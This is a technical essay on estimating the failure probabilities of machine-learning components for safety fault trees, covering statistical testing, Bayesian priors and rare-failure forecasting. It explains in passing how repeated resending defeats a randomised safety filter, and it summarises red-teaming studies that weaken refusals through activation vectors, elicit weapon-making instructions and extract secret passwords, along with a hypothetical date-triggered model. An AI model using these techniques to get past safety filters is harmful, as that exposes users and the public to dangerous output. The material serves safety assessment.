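An average failure rate may not show whether the randomness comes from the choice of input or from the component itself. Suppose two safety filters each let through 1% of dangerous messages. Filter A always lets through the same 1%, while filter B makes a fresh random draw each time and has a 1% chance of letting through any dangerous message. Checking every message twice, and blocking it if either check flags it, does nothing for filter A but cuts filter B's failure probability to 0.0001. Resending a message never helps a user get it past filter A, but a user who can resend it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it past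 filter B. Testers can tell the two filters apart only by running the same messages more than once.

Chance in training affects which model the developer ends up with. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) studied this in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* by training models to detect made-up answers to questions. They define a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training apart from the random draw, including the starting model, data, settings and software. They ran each of 36 recipes 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. A run failed if its detector scored below 0.70 on a fixed test, on which guessing would score about 0.50.

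A training recipe based on the language model BERT-base never failed in 59 runs, while one based on RoBERTa-large failed 12 times. The RoBERTa-large runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random draws, yet most scored about 0.97 and several scored close to chance. Choi and colleagues conclude that the failure probability belongs to "the whole recipe and not to the base model", meaning the model from which training starts. Changing the recipe for the model Mistral-7B reduced the share of failed runs from 21% to 2%. They also surveyed the documentation of 300 published models, none of which reported a failure probability.

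In 12 of the 59 runs, the recipe failed to produce a good detector. That failure rate applies to the recipe, not to a finished detector, which has either passed the test or not. An analyst who entered 12/59 in a fault tree as the chance of missing a made-up answer would be confusing a failure to produce a good detector with an error by a finished one. The recipe's failure rate matters to people who will receive a newly trained model without testing it, such as customers of an automated retraining service.

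For those customers, the average over runs can mislead. The RoBERTa-large detectors had a mean score of 0.884, which corresponds to an error rate of about 12% if made-up and genuine answers are equally common. That rate is correct for one answer checked by a randomly chosen detector, but hardly any customer would have a detector that errs about 12% of the time. Most would have one that errs about 3% of the time, and about one in five would have a much worse one for as long as they used it.

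### A fleet of identical cars

Copies of a single model also share their errors. Suppose 10,000 cars run the same sign detector, which misreads one sign in 10,000, and each car passes 100 signs a day. If the cars come across difficult signs independently of one another, the fleet will misread about 100 signs a day in a million encounters, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130.

Now suppose that the detector reads every sign correctly except one unusual temporary sign. Road crews put it up on one day in 100, beside a bridge that every car crosses once a day. On that day, all 10,000 cars misread it, and on the other 99 days no car misreads anything. Over 100 days, there are 10,000 errors in 100 million encounters, so the error rate is again 0.0001.

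The average per encounter is correct in both cases, and an analyst can use it in a fault tree for one car passing one sign on a day chosen at random. But it does not show how many cars may fail at once, which a city's ambulance service would need to know. If one car misreads the sign at the bridge, the next very probably will too, even though its camera sees the sign from a slightly different angle.

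Daniels and Tudor raise the related objection that running a million copies of a program for an hour is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin restates this as a comparison between one trial on each of a million copies and a million trials on one copy, and sees no relevant difference. Ladkin is right if all the trials are independent draws from the same profile. But trials on a million cars in the same hour are not independent, because the cars share weather and roadworks. The objection is a good reason to doubt that trials across a fleet are independent, but not to deny that software has a failure probability.

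It also shows how a large test can mislead. If the unusual sign first appears on day 100, the fleet will by then have recorded 99 million encounters without an error. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's table, which assumes independence, 30,000 failure-free demands are enough to support a failure probability below 0.0001 with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, 99 million would support a figure about 3,300 times lower, although the true long-run figure is 0.0001. The fleet's operator can at least warn every other car about the sign after the first few reports from the bridge. The owner of a fleet with ageing hoses lacks that advantage, because one split hose doesn't help predict which will split next.

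## Estimating a failure probability from test results

Suppose testers try the pedestrian detector in 3,000 encounters and it finds every pedestrian in time. The observed share of failures is zero, but no sensible analyst would enter zero in the fault tree, because a detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 would pass the same test about three times out of four. Whether testers can estimate the failure probability as tightly as the third premise requires depends on how many demands they can test and what else they are willing to assume.

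### The rule of three

Suppose the test demands are independent draws from the operational profile, and the component fails on each with probability p. The number of failures in n tests then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For k = 0 this shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers with a clean record can ask how large p would have to be for such a record to be a surprise. By convention they count anything with a probability below 5% as a surprise, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and therefore:

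upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

The 3,000 clean encounters support a limit of 0.001 "with 95% confidence", which means that a detector that misses 0.001 or more of pedestrians would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95% chance of being better than 0.001. Calculating that chance requires some belief about the detector before the test.

Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000. Under the rule, supporting that limit takes 15,000 approaches without a miss. Pai's images could come from 2,200 approaches, but 2,200 without a miss would support an upper limit of 0.0014 on the miss probability, not the required 0.0002.

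The limit rises if the component fails during the test, to about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two and 17/n with ten. A component that meets the target can also fail the test by chance. A detector with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half the permitted figure, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a failure. A developer who wants a reasonable chance of passing needs either a component far better than the target or a longer test that allows a few failures. The testers have to fix the length of the test in advance, because if they keep testing until the result meets the target, components that are not good enough will pass more than 5% of the time.

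A further problem is that machine learning developers rarely have just one model. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that developers who evaluate several models on the test set must control the process carefully or lose their guarantee. If 20 models each miss exactly 0.001 of pedestrians, and each is tested on its own set of 3,000 encounters, each model has a 5% chance of missing none, and the chance that at least one model misses none is 64%. A developer who ships a model because it passed in this way has learned almost nothing about it. To bring the overall risk back to 5%, the developer has to allow each model only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which raises the upper limit on the failure probability after n encounters without a miss from 3/n to 6/n.

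### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statisticians begin with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about p before the test, and update it with the results. If every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely beforehand, the estimate after the test is:

(failures + 1) / (tests + 2)

After 3,000 clean encounters, this gives 1/3,002, or about 0.00033. This figure is the probability that the detector fails on the next encounter, given the prior and the results, so an analyst can enter it directly in a fault tree. The rule of three instead gives a cautious upper limit, about three times as high.

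The table shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. The last row describes an assessor whose prior confidence in the detector is equivalent to 10,000 tests without a failure.

| Prior | No failures in 3,000 tests | 30 failures in 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 0.00033 | 0.0103 |
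| Jeffreys | 0.00017 | 0.0102 |
| Worth 10,000 clean tests | 0.00008 | 0.0024 |

The choice between the two standard priors hardly matters when tests produce many failures, but it changes the estimated failure probability by a factor of two when they produce none. An assessor who is confident in the detector can then lower the estimate by a factor of four through the choice of prior alone. The flat prior is also less neutral than it looks, because it assigns a 50% probability to the detector missing more than half of all pedestrians, which nobody who had trained one would believe.

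Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior beliefs without inventing a whole distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set it out for conventional software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only what they can defend, for example "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0001". Many priors fit that statement, and the analyst uses whichever gives the most pessimistic result.

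Before any testing, the worst-case prior puts 90% of its weight on a failure probability of exactly 0.0001 and the remaining 10% on certain failure, so the estimate is about 0.1. Testing soon rules out certain failure, and the worst-case estimate falls to about 0.00023 after 300 clean demands and about 0.00011 after 3,000. For 3,000 demands, the worst-case prior puts the remaining 10% at around 0.00045, which is high enough to raise the estimate, although a component with that failure probability would still pass all 3,000 tests about a quarter of the time. More testing can never bring the worst-case estimate below 0.0001, because a failure probability of exactly 0.0001 is also consistent with the assessor's stated belief.

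The result is much better than the flat prior's 0.00033, but it depends on the 90%, which someone has to justify. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, consider such prior knowledge quite hard to obtain for deep learning. With conventional software, an assessor can point to the design and to the record of similar products. For a newly trained network, an assessor may have little evidence beyond the test results, and using those for the prior as well would count them twice.

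### One failure in a billion hours

The rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure to support a limit of one failure in a billion hours. That would take one machine about 340,000 years of continuous running, or a thousand machines about 340 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that statistical testing could not establish the reliability required of the most critical aircraft software.

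Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An assessor with no strong prior view who has seen a program run for t hours without failure should assign a probability of t/(t + s) to its running another s hours without failure. After a year without failure, the odds of another such year are therefore even. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must either have already seen a billion or have been almost as confident that the program could achieve them before the test began. They looked for evidence that might justify such confidence, including the quality of the development process and experience with earlier products, and found none strong enough.

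In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles it would take to assess the death rate of self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has a death rate no higher than this, it would need to be driven 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the car's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

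These times are long because the fleet is small and deaths are rare. Under the same assumptions, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for the equivalent claim about injuries. Software updates are a harder problem, because each one can make the count out of date, as a bug fix does for a conventional program.

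The usual reply is that components seldom need failure probabilities this low. The detector in the fault tree needs only 0.001 per encounter because the backup sensor catches most of what it misses, and any developer can test 3,000 encounters. This argument is sound as long as there is also evidence for the backup's failure probability and for how often both sensors miss together.

The acceptable failure rate for a component depends heavily on the rest of the system. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) analyses a camera-based landing aid that the Swiss company Daedalean built for small aircraft and tested in flight with the FAA. The paper classes unnoticed wrong guidance as major when the system only advises a pilot, who can see the runway and correct the approach, and as catastrophic when the system lands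 the aircraft by itself. The FAA's limits for large aircraft allow one major failure in 100,000 flight hours and one catastrophic failure in a billion. A hundred aircraft flying day and night could support the first limit in about four months, but would need 3,400 years to support the second. The paper therefore calls for an independent monitor in the autonomous version.

Another advantage of testing components rather than whole cars is that a network can process recorded images far faster than a vehicle could encounter them, so computing time matters little. The main constraint is the supply of demands that come from the right profile and have trustworthy labels.

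### Summing over cells

Zhao and colleagues tried to get more out of each labelled example. Ordinary testing asks whether the network is right about one exact input. Their method also tests many slightly altered versions of that input and weights the result by how often inputs of that sort occur. It has four steps, which Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, later set out more fully:

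1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. The testers find the shortest distance between any two examples with different labels and make the cells slightly smaller, so that everything inside a cell should have the same right answer.
2. Estimate how often an input falls in each cell. The testers place a smooth bump over every recorded input, add up the bumps, and read off the height at the centre of the cell. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation. The recordings need no labels.
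3. Estimate the probability of a wrong answer within each cell, by drawing random points from it and counting the network's errors.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the products:

failure probability = sum over all cells i of P(input falls in cell i) × P(wrong answer in cell i)

This is the sum over inputs by which Pai defines a model's failure probability, with cells in place of single inputs.

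To count errors in the third step, the testers must know the right answer for each cell. If the cell contains a labelled example, they use its label. If it contains examples with different labels, they conservatively set its error probability to 1. Many cells contain no examples. For those, the testers take the network's most common answer in the cell as the right one, assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell.

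Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points in a square, which the network had to sort into classes, and on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

| Data | Error on an ordinary test set | Average over cells, equally weighted | Cell-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
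| Points, sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Points, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

In the main example, the shortest distance between differently labelled points was 0.004013, so the testers used 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. The network made most of its errors near the border between the classes, where inputs were also most common. Weighting the cells by how often inputs fell in them therefore raised the estimated failure probability from 0.0030 to 0.0049.

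The gap between this estimate and the ordinary test error is more troubling. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent the operational profile, so both figures should measure roughly the same thing. Yet the cell-based estimate is less than a third of the test error in the main example and about a tenth of it with sparse data. They attribute the gap to the networks' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But a robust network can be wrong throughout an empty cell, and the method would record no error there because it takes the label from the network's own vote. The smoothing may also lower the estimate, since the bumps in the main example were 0.2 wide in a square of side 1, broad enough to shift weight away from the crowded border where the errors were. An analyst who has both numbers should not prefer the lower one merely because its derivation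 is more elaborate.

The confidence limit covers only the uncertainty that remains if every assumption holds, so it does not account for the chance that an assumption is wrong. For the main example, the published upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.004899, barely above the estimate. The formula gives that limit only if the 0.000004 in the results table is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, as the column heading says, the limit should be about 0.0088.

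Images are harder because they have so many cells. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so even distinguishing only light from dark in each pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided this smaller space into cells. They then examined only the most frequent cells, 170,000 for MNIST at 0.43 seconds each (about 20 hours of computing) and 23,000 for CIFAR-10 at 6.74 seconds each (about 43 hours). They gave no confidence limits for these results.

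Here the estimates were higher than the test error. For CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.234, nearly three times the test error of 0.085. The altered images differ from real ones by small changes to the pixels, which are well known to cause errors in image networks. Which figure is closer to the true failure probability depends on whether such changes occur in use as often as the method assumes. Zhao and colleagues treat all inputs within a cell as equally likely, but acknowledge that real variation, for instance in lighting, may be distributed differently.

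Dong and colleagues replaced the most frequent cells with a random sample of recorded images. They examined a small neighbourhood around each image and averaged the results, giving more weight to common kinds of image. The estimates stabilised as the sample grew. The weighting is doubtful, however, because the method assumes that the recordings already reflect the operational profile. If they do, common kinds of image appear more often in the sample, and the weights count their frequency a second time.

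Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with networks trained on deliberately altered images. For CIFAR-10, this training nearly doubled the ordinary test error, from 0.085 to 0.163, but lowered the cell-based estimate, so an analyst would choose a different network depending on which measure they used. On a wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, the same training cut the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that a loss of that size can make the network less reliable overall.

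### Bounds from the training data

Learning theorists can bound a network's error without a separate test. A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that a network's error on new inputs will exceed its error on the training data by no more than a stated margin. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the random draw of the training set, and the margin shrinks as the set grows. Kaindl and Kramer proposed using such bounds in hazard analysis. Developers would train a network, measure its errors and calculate the bound, then add data and start again if the bound was too high.

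The simplest bound of this kind extends the rule of three. A network with a failure probability of ε or more gets n random examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If training could have picked any of M networks, the chance that at least one network as bad as that fits all the examples is at most M times as large. Setting this to 5% gives:

upper limit on failure probability ≈ (ln M + 3) / n

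With M = 1 this is 3/n again, and with M = 20 it is 6/n, the limit for a developer with 20 models. But training selects from every network that the weights can express. If each weight has 16 bits, 1,000 weights allow 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ different networks, and ln M is about 11,000. The table gives the limits for a network that gets all of a million examples right.

| What the developer chose from | Upper limit |
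|---|---|
| One network, fixed before the test | 0.000003 |
| 20 networks | 0.000006 |
| All networks with 1,000 weights | 0.011 |
| All networks with 1,000,000 weights | 11 |

The last limit is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The developer would need 11 billion examples to bring it down to 0.001, even though a million weights is small for an image network. The limit is so high because it has to hold for the worst network that could have fitted the data, so the actual network may still be excellent.

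Theorists have found better ways to count. For example, a developer who can compress a trained network into a much shorter description can count the bits in that description instead of the bits in the weights. A million-weight network compressed to 16,000 bits would have a limit of 0.011 in the table. The compression bounds that Kaindl and Kramer reviewed in 2020 still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude, but they tended to rank networks in the right order, which made them more useful for choosing a network than for giving it a failure probability.

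Aviation researchers later tried several bounds on practical tasks, including transcribing air traffic control messages and detecting damage to aircraft. EASA's *MLEAP*, the 2024 summary of a project that Airbus Protect and two partners carried out for the agency, reports precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. The project also found developers who misunderstood the bounds. Networks that score better on some of the bounds, which are based on the size of the weights, tend to do worse on new data.

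For a large network, then, a developer who can spare labelled examples does better to keep them out of training and apply the rule of three. Both methods require the examples to be representative of the demands in use, which is hard to reconcile with good engineering. Kaindl and Kramer want developers to add edge cases and near misses whenever a bound is too high, but acknowledge that the training data may then no longer match the conditions of use.

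The opposite problem is that some examples are too dangerous to collect. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible positions of an approaching aircraft into 1,000 cells and found that their data covered about 700. Most of the empty cells were positions too dangerous to fly just to collect images, such as a steep approach from far off to one side. Even if the network makes no errors in the covered cells, those results put no upper bound on its failure rate in the empty ones.

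## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

Some failures are missing from a test only because the test is too short. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a request it should refuse on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred. By the rule of three, a million-prompt test with no failures supports an upper limit of three in a million, which would allow 30,000 such prompts in ten billion. An analyst who needs a lower figure has to use something other than a plain count of failures.

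### Testing more often where failure is likely

In importance sampling, testers draw demands from a distribution in which failures are common, then weight each failure to undo the change:

failure probability ≈ average over all tests of w(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

As before, P(x) is the probability of input x in use, and w(x) is 1 if the component fails on it and 0 otherwise. Q(x) is the probability of x in the test.

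Suppose that one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 is with someone pushing a bicycle at night. A car's detector misses a tenth of these people and never misses anyone else, so its failure probability per encounter is 0.00001. An ordinary test of 1,000 encounters would almost certainly show no misses. The testers instead use people pushing bicycles at night in 500 of the 1,000 encounters, and the detector misses 50 of them. Such encounters are 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so each miss counts as 1/5,000 of a miss. The 50 misses therefore count as 0.01, and dividing by the 1,000 encounters gives 0.00001, which matches the detector's actual failure probability.

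But the other 500 encounters represent nearly all the traffic. A single miss among them would count as two and raise the estimate about 200-fold, to 0.002. Even with no misses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.006 on the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians. Importance sampling therefore suits testers who already have good evidence about ordinary demands, and who know which unusual demands to worry about and how common they are.

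With a language model, testers can keep the prompt the same and change the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful prompts to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the prompts when they took only its most likely answer, but 74% of the prompts produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. To need fewer tries, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a refusal-weakening vector to its activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This estimate leaves out any harmful answer that the unsafe version could never give, so they could also blend in some of the original model.

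The results matched those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But direct sampling used 10,000 answers per prompt, so it can hardly confirm an estimate much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by orders of magnitude. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the average over an operational profile, which is what a fault tree needs.

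### Extending the upper tail

Testers can also learn from near-failures. They give each input a continuous score for how close the component came to failing, fit a curve to the highest scores, and extend that curve to inputs rarer than any in the test. In the car example, the score could be based on how much room the car had left to brake when the detector reported the pedestrian.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to language models. Their starting point is p, the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output, which they convert to a score:

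score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold falls nearly linearly as the threshold rises, once the threshold is high enough. If a line with slope a and intercept b is fitted to this relationship using the ten highest test scores, the score that one prompt in n will exceed is −(ln n + b)/a.

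Each time n grows tenfold, the exponent of p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.002, for one prompt in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 0.017, for one in 100,000.

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, trying to obtain instructions for making it. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

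| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the prompts in use | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold (1,000 test prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecast of the highest p was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The last row is closest to what a fault tree needs. If 500,000 prompts have a 40% chance of producing at least one harmful output, the failure probability per prompt is about one in a million. But an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is a factor of 20, and most of that error could carry through to the top of the tree. These forecasts are more useful for deciding whether a failure deserves attention before release than for filling in a failure budget.

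The conditions were also favourable. The test prompts and the prompts in use came from the same generator, and the sets of prompts in use were at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. In most experiments, "harmful output" meant a specific sentence or keyword, whose probability the researchers could compute without sampling any answers.

### Which way the forecast errs

Schwarzer and Niekum identified the sources of error in this forecast. One is chance variation in the highest test scores. The standard procedure estimates that one prompt in 1,001 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores. The true fraction varies from test to test and, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. The procedure therefore makes high scores look more common than they are, and the forecast is usually too high.

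The shape of the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. A straight line overshoots the scores if they rise more and more slowly towards the rare end, as they do in a bell curve, and undershoots them if they rise faster and faster. A rare kind of input that is missing from the test but present in use always makes the forecast too low, because the line describes only the other inputs.

On real prompts, the forecasts under-predicted the worst case for all eleven models that Schwarzer and Niekum tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, extending the line from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. A developer going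 from a million test prompts to ten billion in use would have to extend the line much further.

### Amplifying a failure and extrapolating back

When developers train a model to stop making a mistake, the mistake may become too rare to count, but testers can make it common again by reversing the change. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, built a method on this idea. Their main example is a version of the language model Qwen3-8B with extra training to compare secret tokens safely in code. It fails when it writes a plain comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically contain no failure. The method has three steps:

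1. Amplify the failure. At each word, the researchers compare the probabilities before and after the extra training, and push the earlier model in the opposite direction. The strength of the push, α, is −1 for the newly trained model, 0 for the earlier one, and positive beyond that.
2. Locate a suitable strength. They sample outputs at many strengths and measure how far the model's output distribution has moved. From this they estimate where the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a straight line, without having to label any outputs.
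3. Estimate the original rate. They label 1,024 outputs at the chosen strength. In the main example, α was 4.5 and 124 outputs were failures, a rate of 12%. The word probabilities of those failures give the slope s of the line.

The newly trained model is 5.5 steps back along the line, so its failure rate is about 0.12 × e^(−5.5s).

Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000. The researchers also applied importance sampling to the same labelled outputs. Both approaches worked well for short expressions, which can go wrong in only one way, but their results differed on longer functions, where a program can fail in several ways. The table shows four of the twelve longer cases. A ratio of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count, and the last column gives the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared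 among the amplified failures.

| Failure rate by direct count | Extrapolated estimate ÷ count | Importance sampling ÷ count | Failures also found by amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 0.00008 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 0.0039 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 0.00019 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

In the first row, importance sampling gave a figure almost 80 times too low, and the upper end of its 95% interval was 2% of the direct count. Importance sampling is correct on average over many batches, but a single batch may contain none of the programs that account for most of the failures. An interval calculated from that batch will not reflect them. Extrapolation was much more accurate in the first row, but it was eight times too low in the second and five times too high in the third. Testers cannot know which row matches their own case, because the last column requires the direct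 count they are trying to avoid.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested fixed prompts on one model, and they knew which failure to look for. They also needed access to the model from before the extra training, which a developer has but an outside assessor may not.

### Estimating from activations and weights

Importance sampling requires testers to find some inputs or outputs that fail, which may be practically impossible. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives a clearer example, a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate the hash's probability by treating the program's output as random. Wu and Hilton asked whether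 similar reasoning about a network's internals could replace the search for failures.

They fed random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) to small language models of one to four layers, and estimated how often a given rare token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They used about four billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each method 65,536 runs.

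One of their methods records the activations just before the output and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recorded activations into about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

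This method did better than plain sampling and worse than importance sampling. But the comparison favored methods that often returned zero, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Importance sampling often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations gave estimates that were too high.

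Parulekar and Liu's own method moves towards the rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the activations closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them for the next. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep a tenth would give one in a billion. The estimates had less overall bias, but they scattered more widely from token to token, and some of the activations may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu do not regard their estimates as safety guarantees.

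In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tried to do without sample runs. They started from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculated how each layer's weights change the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations. With about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. Plain sampling with the same amount of computing would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

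Those networks had random weights, and the method's guarantees do not extend to trained ones. The Alignment Research Center, where both Wus and Hilton did this work, has a collection of tiny trained networks called *AlgZoo*, including one with 432 parameters. The centre would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on that network by such reasoning. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the centre's researchers, explains that the centre still needs a way to account for the structure that training adds to the weights, and another to handle real-world inputs. Neither exists yet for a network as large as an analyst would want to include in a fault tree.

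### When the worst failures are of another kind

Tail extrapolation assumes that rare failures are more extreme versions of the near-failures seen in testing. Suppose a pedestrian detector finds almost everyone who is upright, sometimes only narrowly, but never finds a person lying in the road. If one encounter in 100,000 is with such a person, a test of 10,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including none. If extrapolating from the near-failures then gives a forecast of one miss in ten million encounters, the true rate is about 100 times as high.

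A second detector that behaves identically on upright people and also finds those on the ground would produce the same scores in that test, so an analyst cannot distinguish the two detectors by fitting a different curve. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0003, which is correct for both. To justify a lower limit, the analyst needs a reason from outside the test scores to believe that there is no separate kind of failure.

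Importance sampling would reveal the problem only if the testers had thought to include people lying down. Recombining activations probably would not help, because all the parts would come from encounters with upright people.

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its rare failures become easier to forecast. In one experiment, they gave a model a secret password and prompts that tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially effective kind, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891, representing deployment, usually contained at least one. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small and a large set, made a forecast from the small set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error on the large one. This cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, whereas training the model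 directly to keep the secret cut it by a factor of less than six.

Forecasts can also become more accurate because the model becomes less safe. In a version without safeguards, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version blocked changes that would raise a prompt's risk score, and its highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

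However, the training sets included the rare kind of prompt. The method can make a known kind of failure easier to forecast from a small test, but there is no evidence that it works for a kind the developers have never collected examples of.

For the car, the practical course is to look for such kinds of encounter directly and give each its own branch in the fault tree, with its own frequency and failure probability. People lying in the road would then contribute 0.00001 × 1, or 100 times the forecast of 0.0000001 for everyone else. The analyst can use the forecast as a best estimate for the kinds of encounter in the test. For kinds nobody has thought of, the only upper limit the test supports is still 0.0003.

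## What conformal prediction guarantees

The methods so far leave a component's answers unchanged and estimate how often they are wrong. In conformal prediction, a developer instead chooses an acceptable error rate, say 1%, and widens the component's answers until they are wrong no more often than that. The component might then report that a pedestrian is between 27.6 and 32.4 metres away, rather than 30 metres away. This range is called a prediction set. For a classifier, the prediction set is a list of possible labels. A prediction set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true answer.

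Whether an analyst can enter the chosen error rate in a fault tree without estimating a failure rate depends on what the guarantee averages over and on how the rest of the system uses the prediction set.

### From a score to a prediction set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, for which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a short recipe. Applied to a network that estimates a pedestrian's distance from a camera picture, it has four steps:

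1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits an input. For a distance, the score can be the gap in metres between the answer and the network's estimate. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability that the network gives to the label.
2. Collect n labelled examples that played no part in training, known as the calibration set, and calculate the score of the true answer for each.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up, where α is the chosen error rate.
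4. For each new input, output every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

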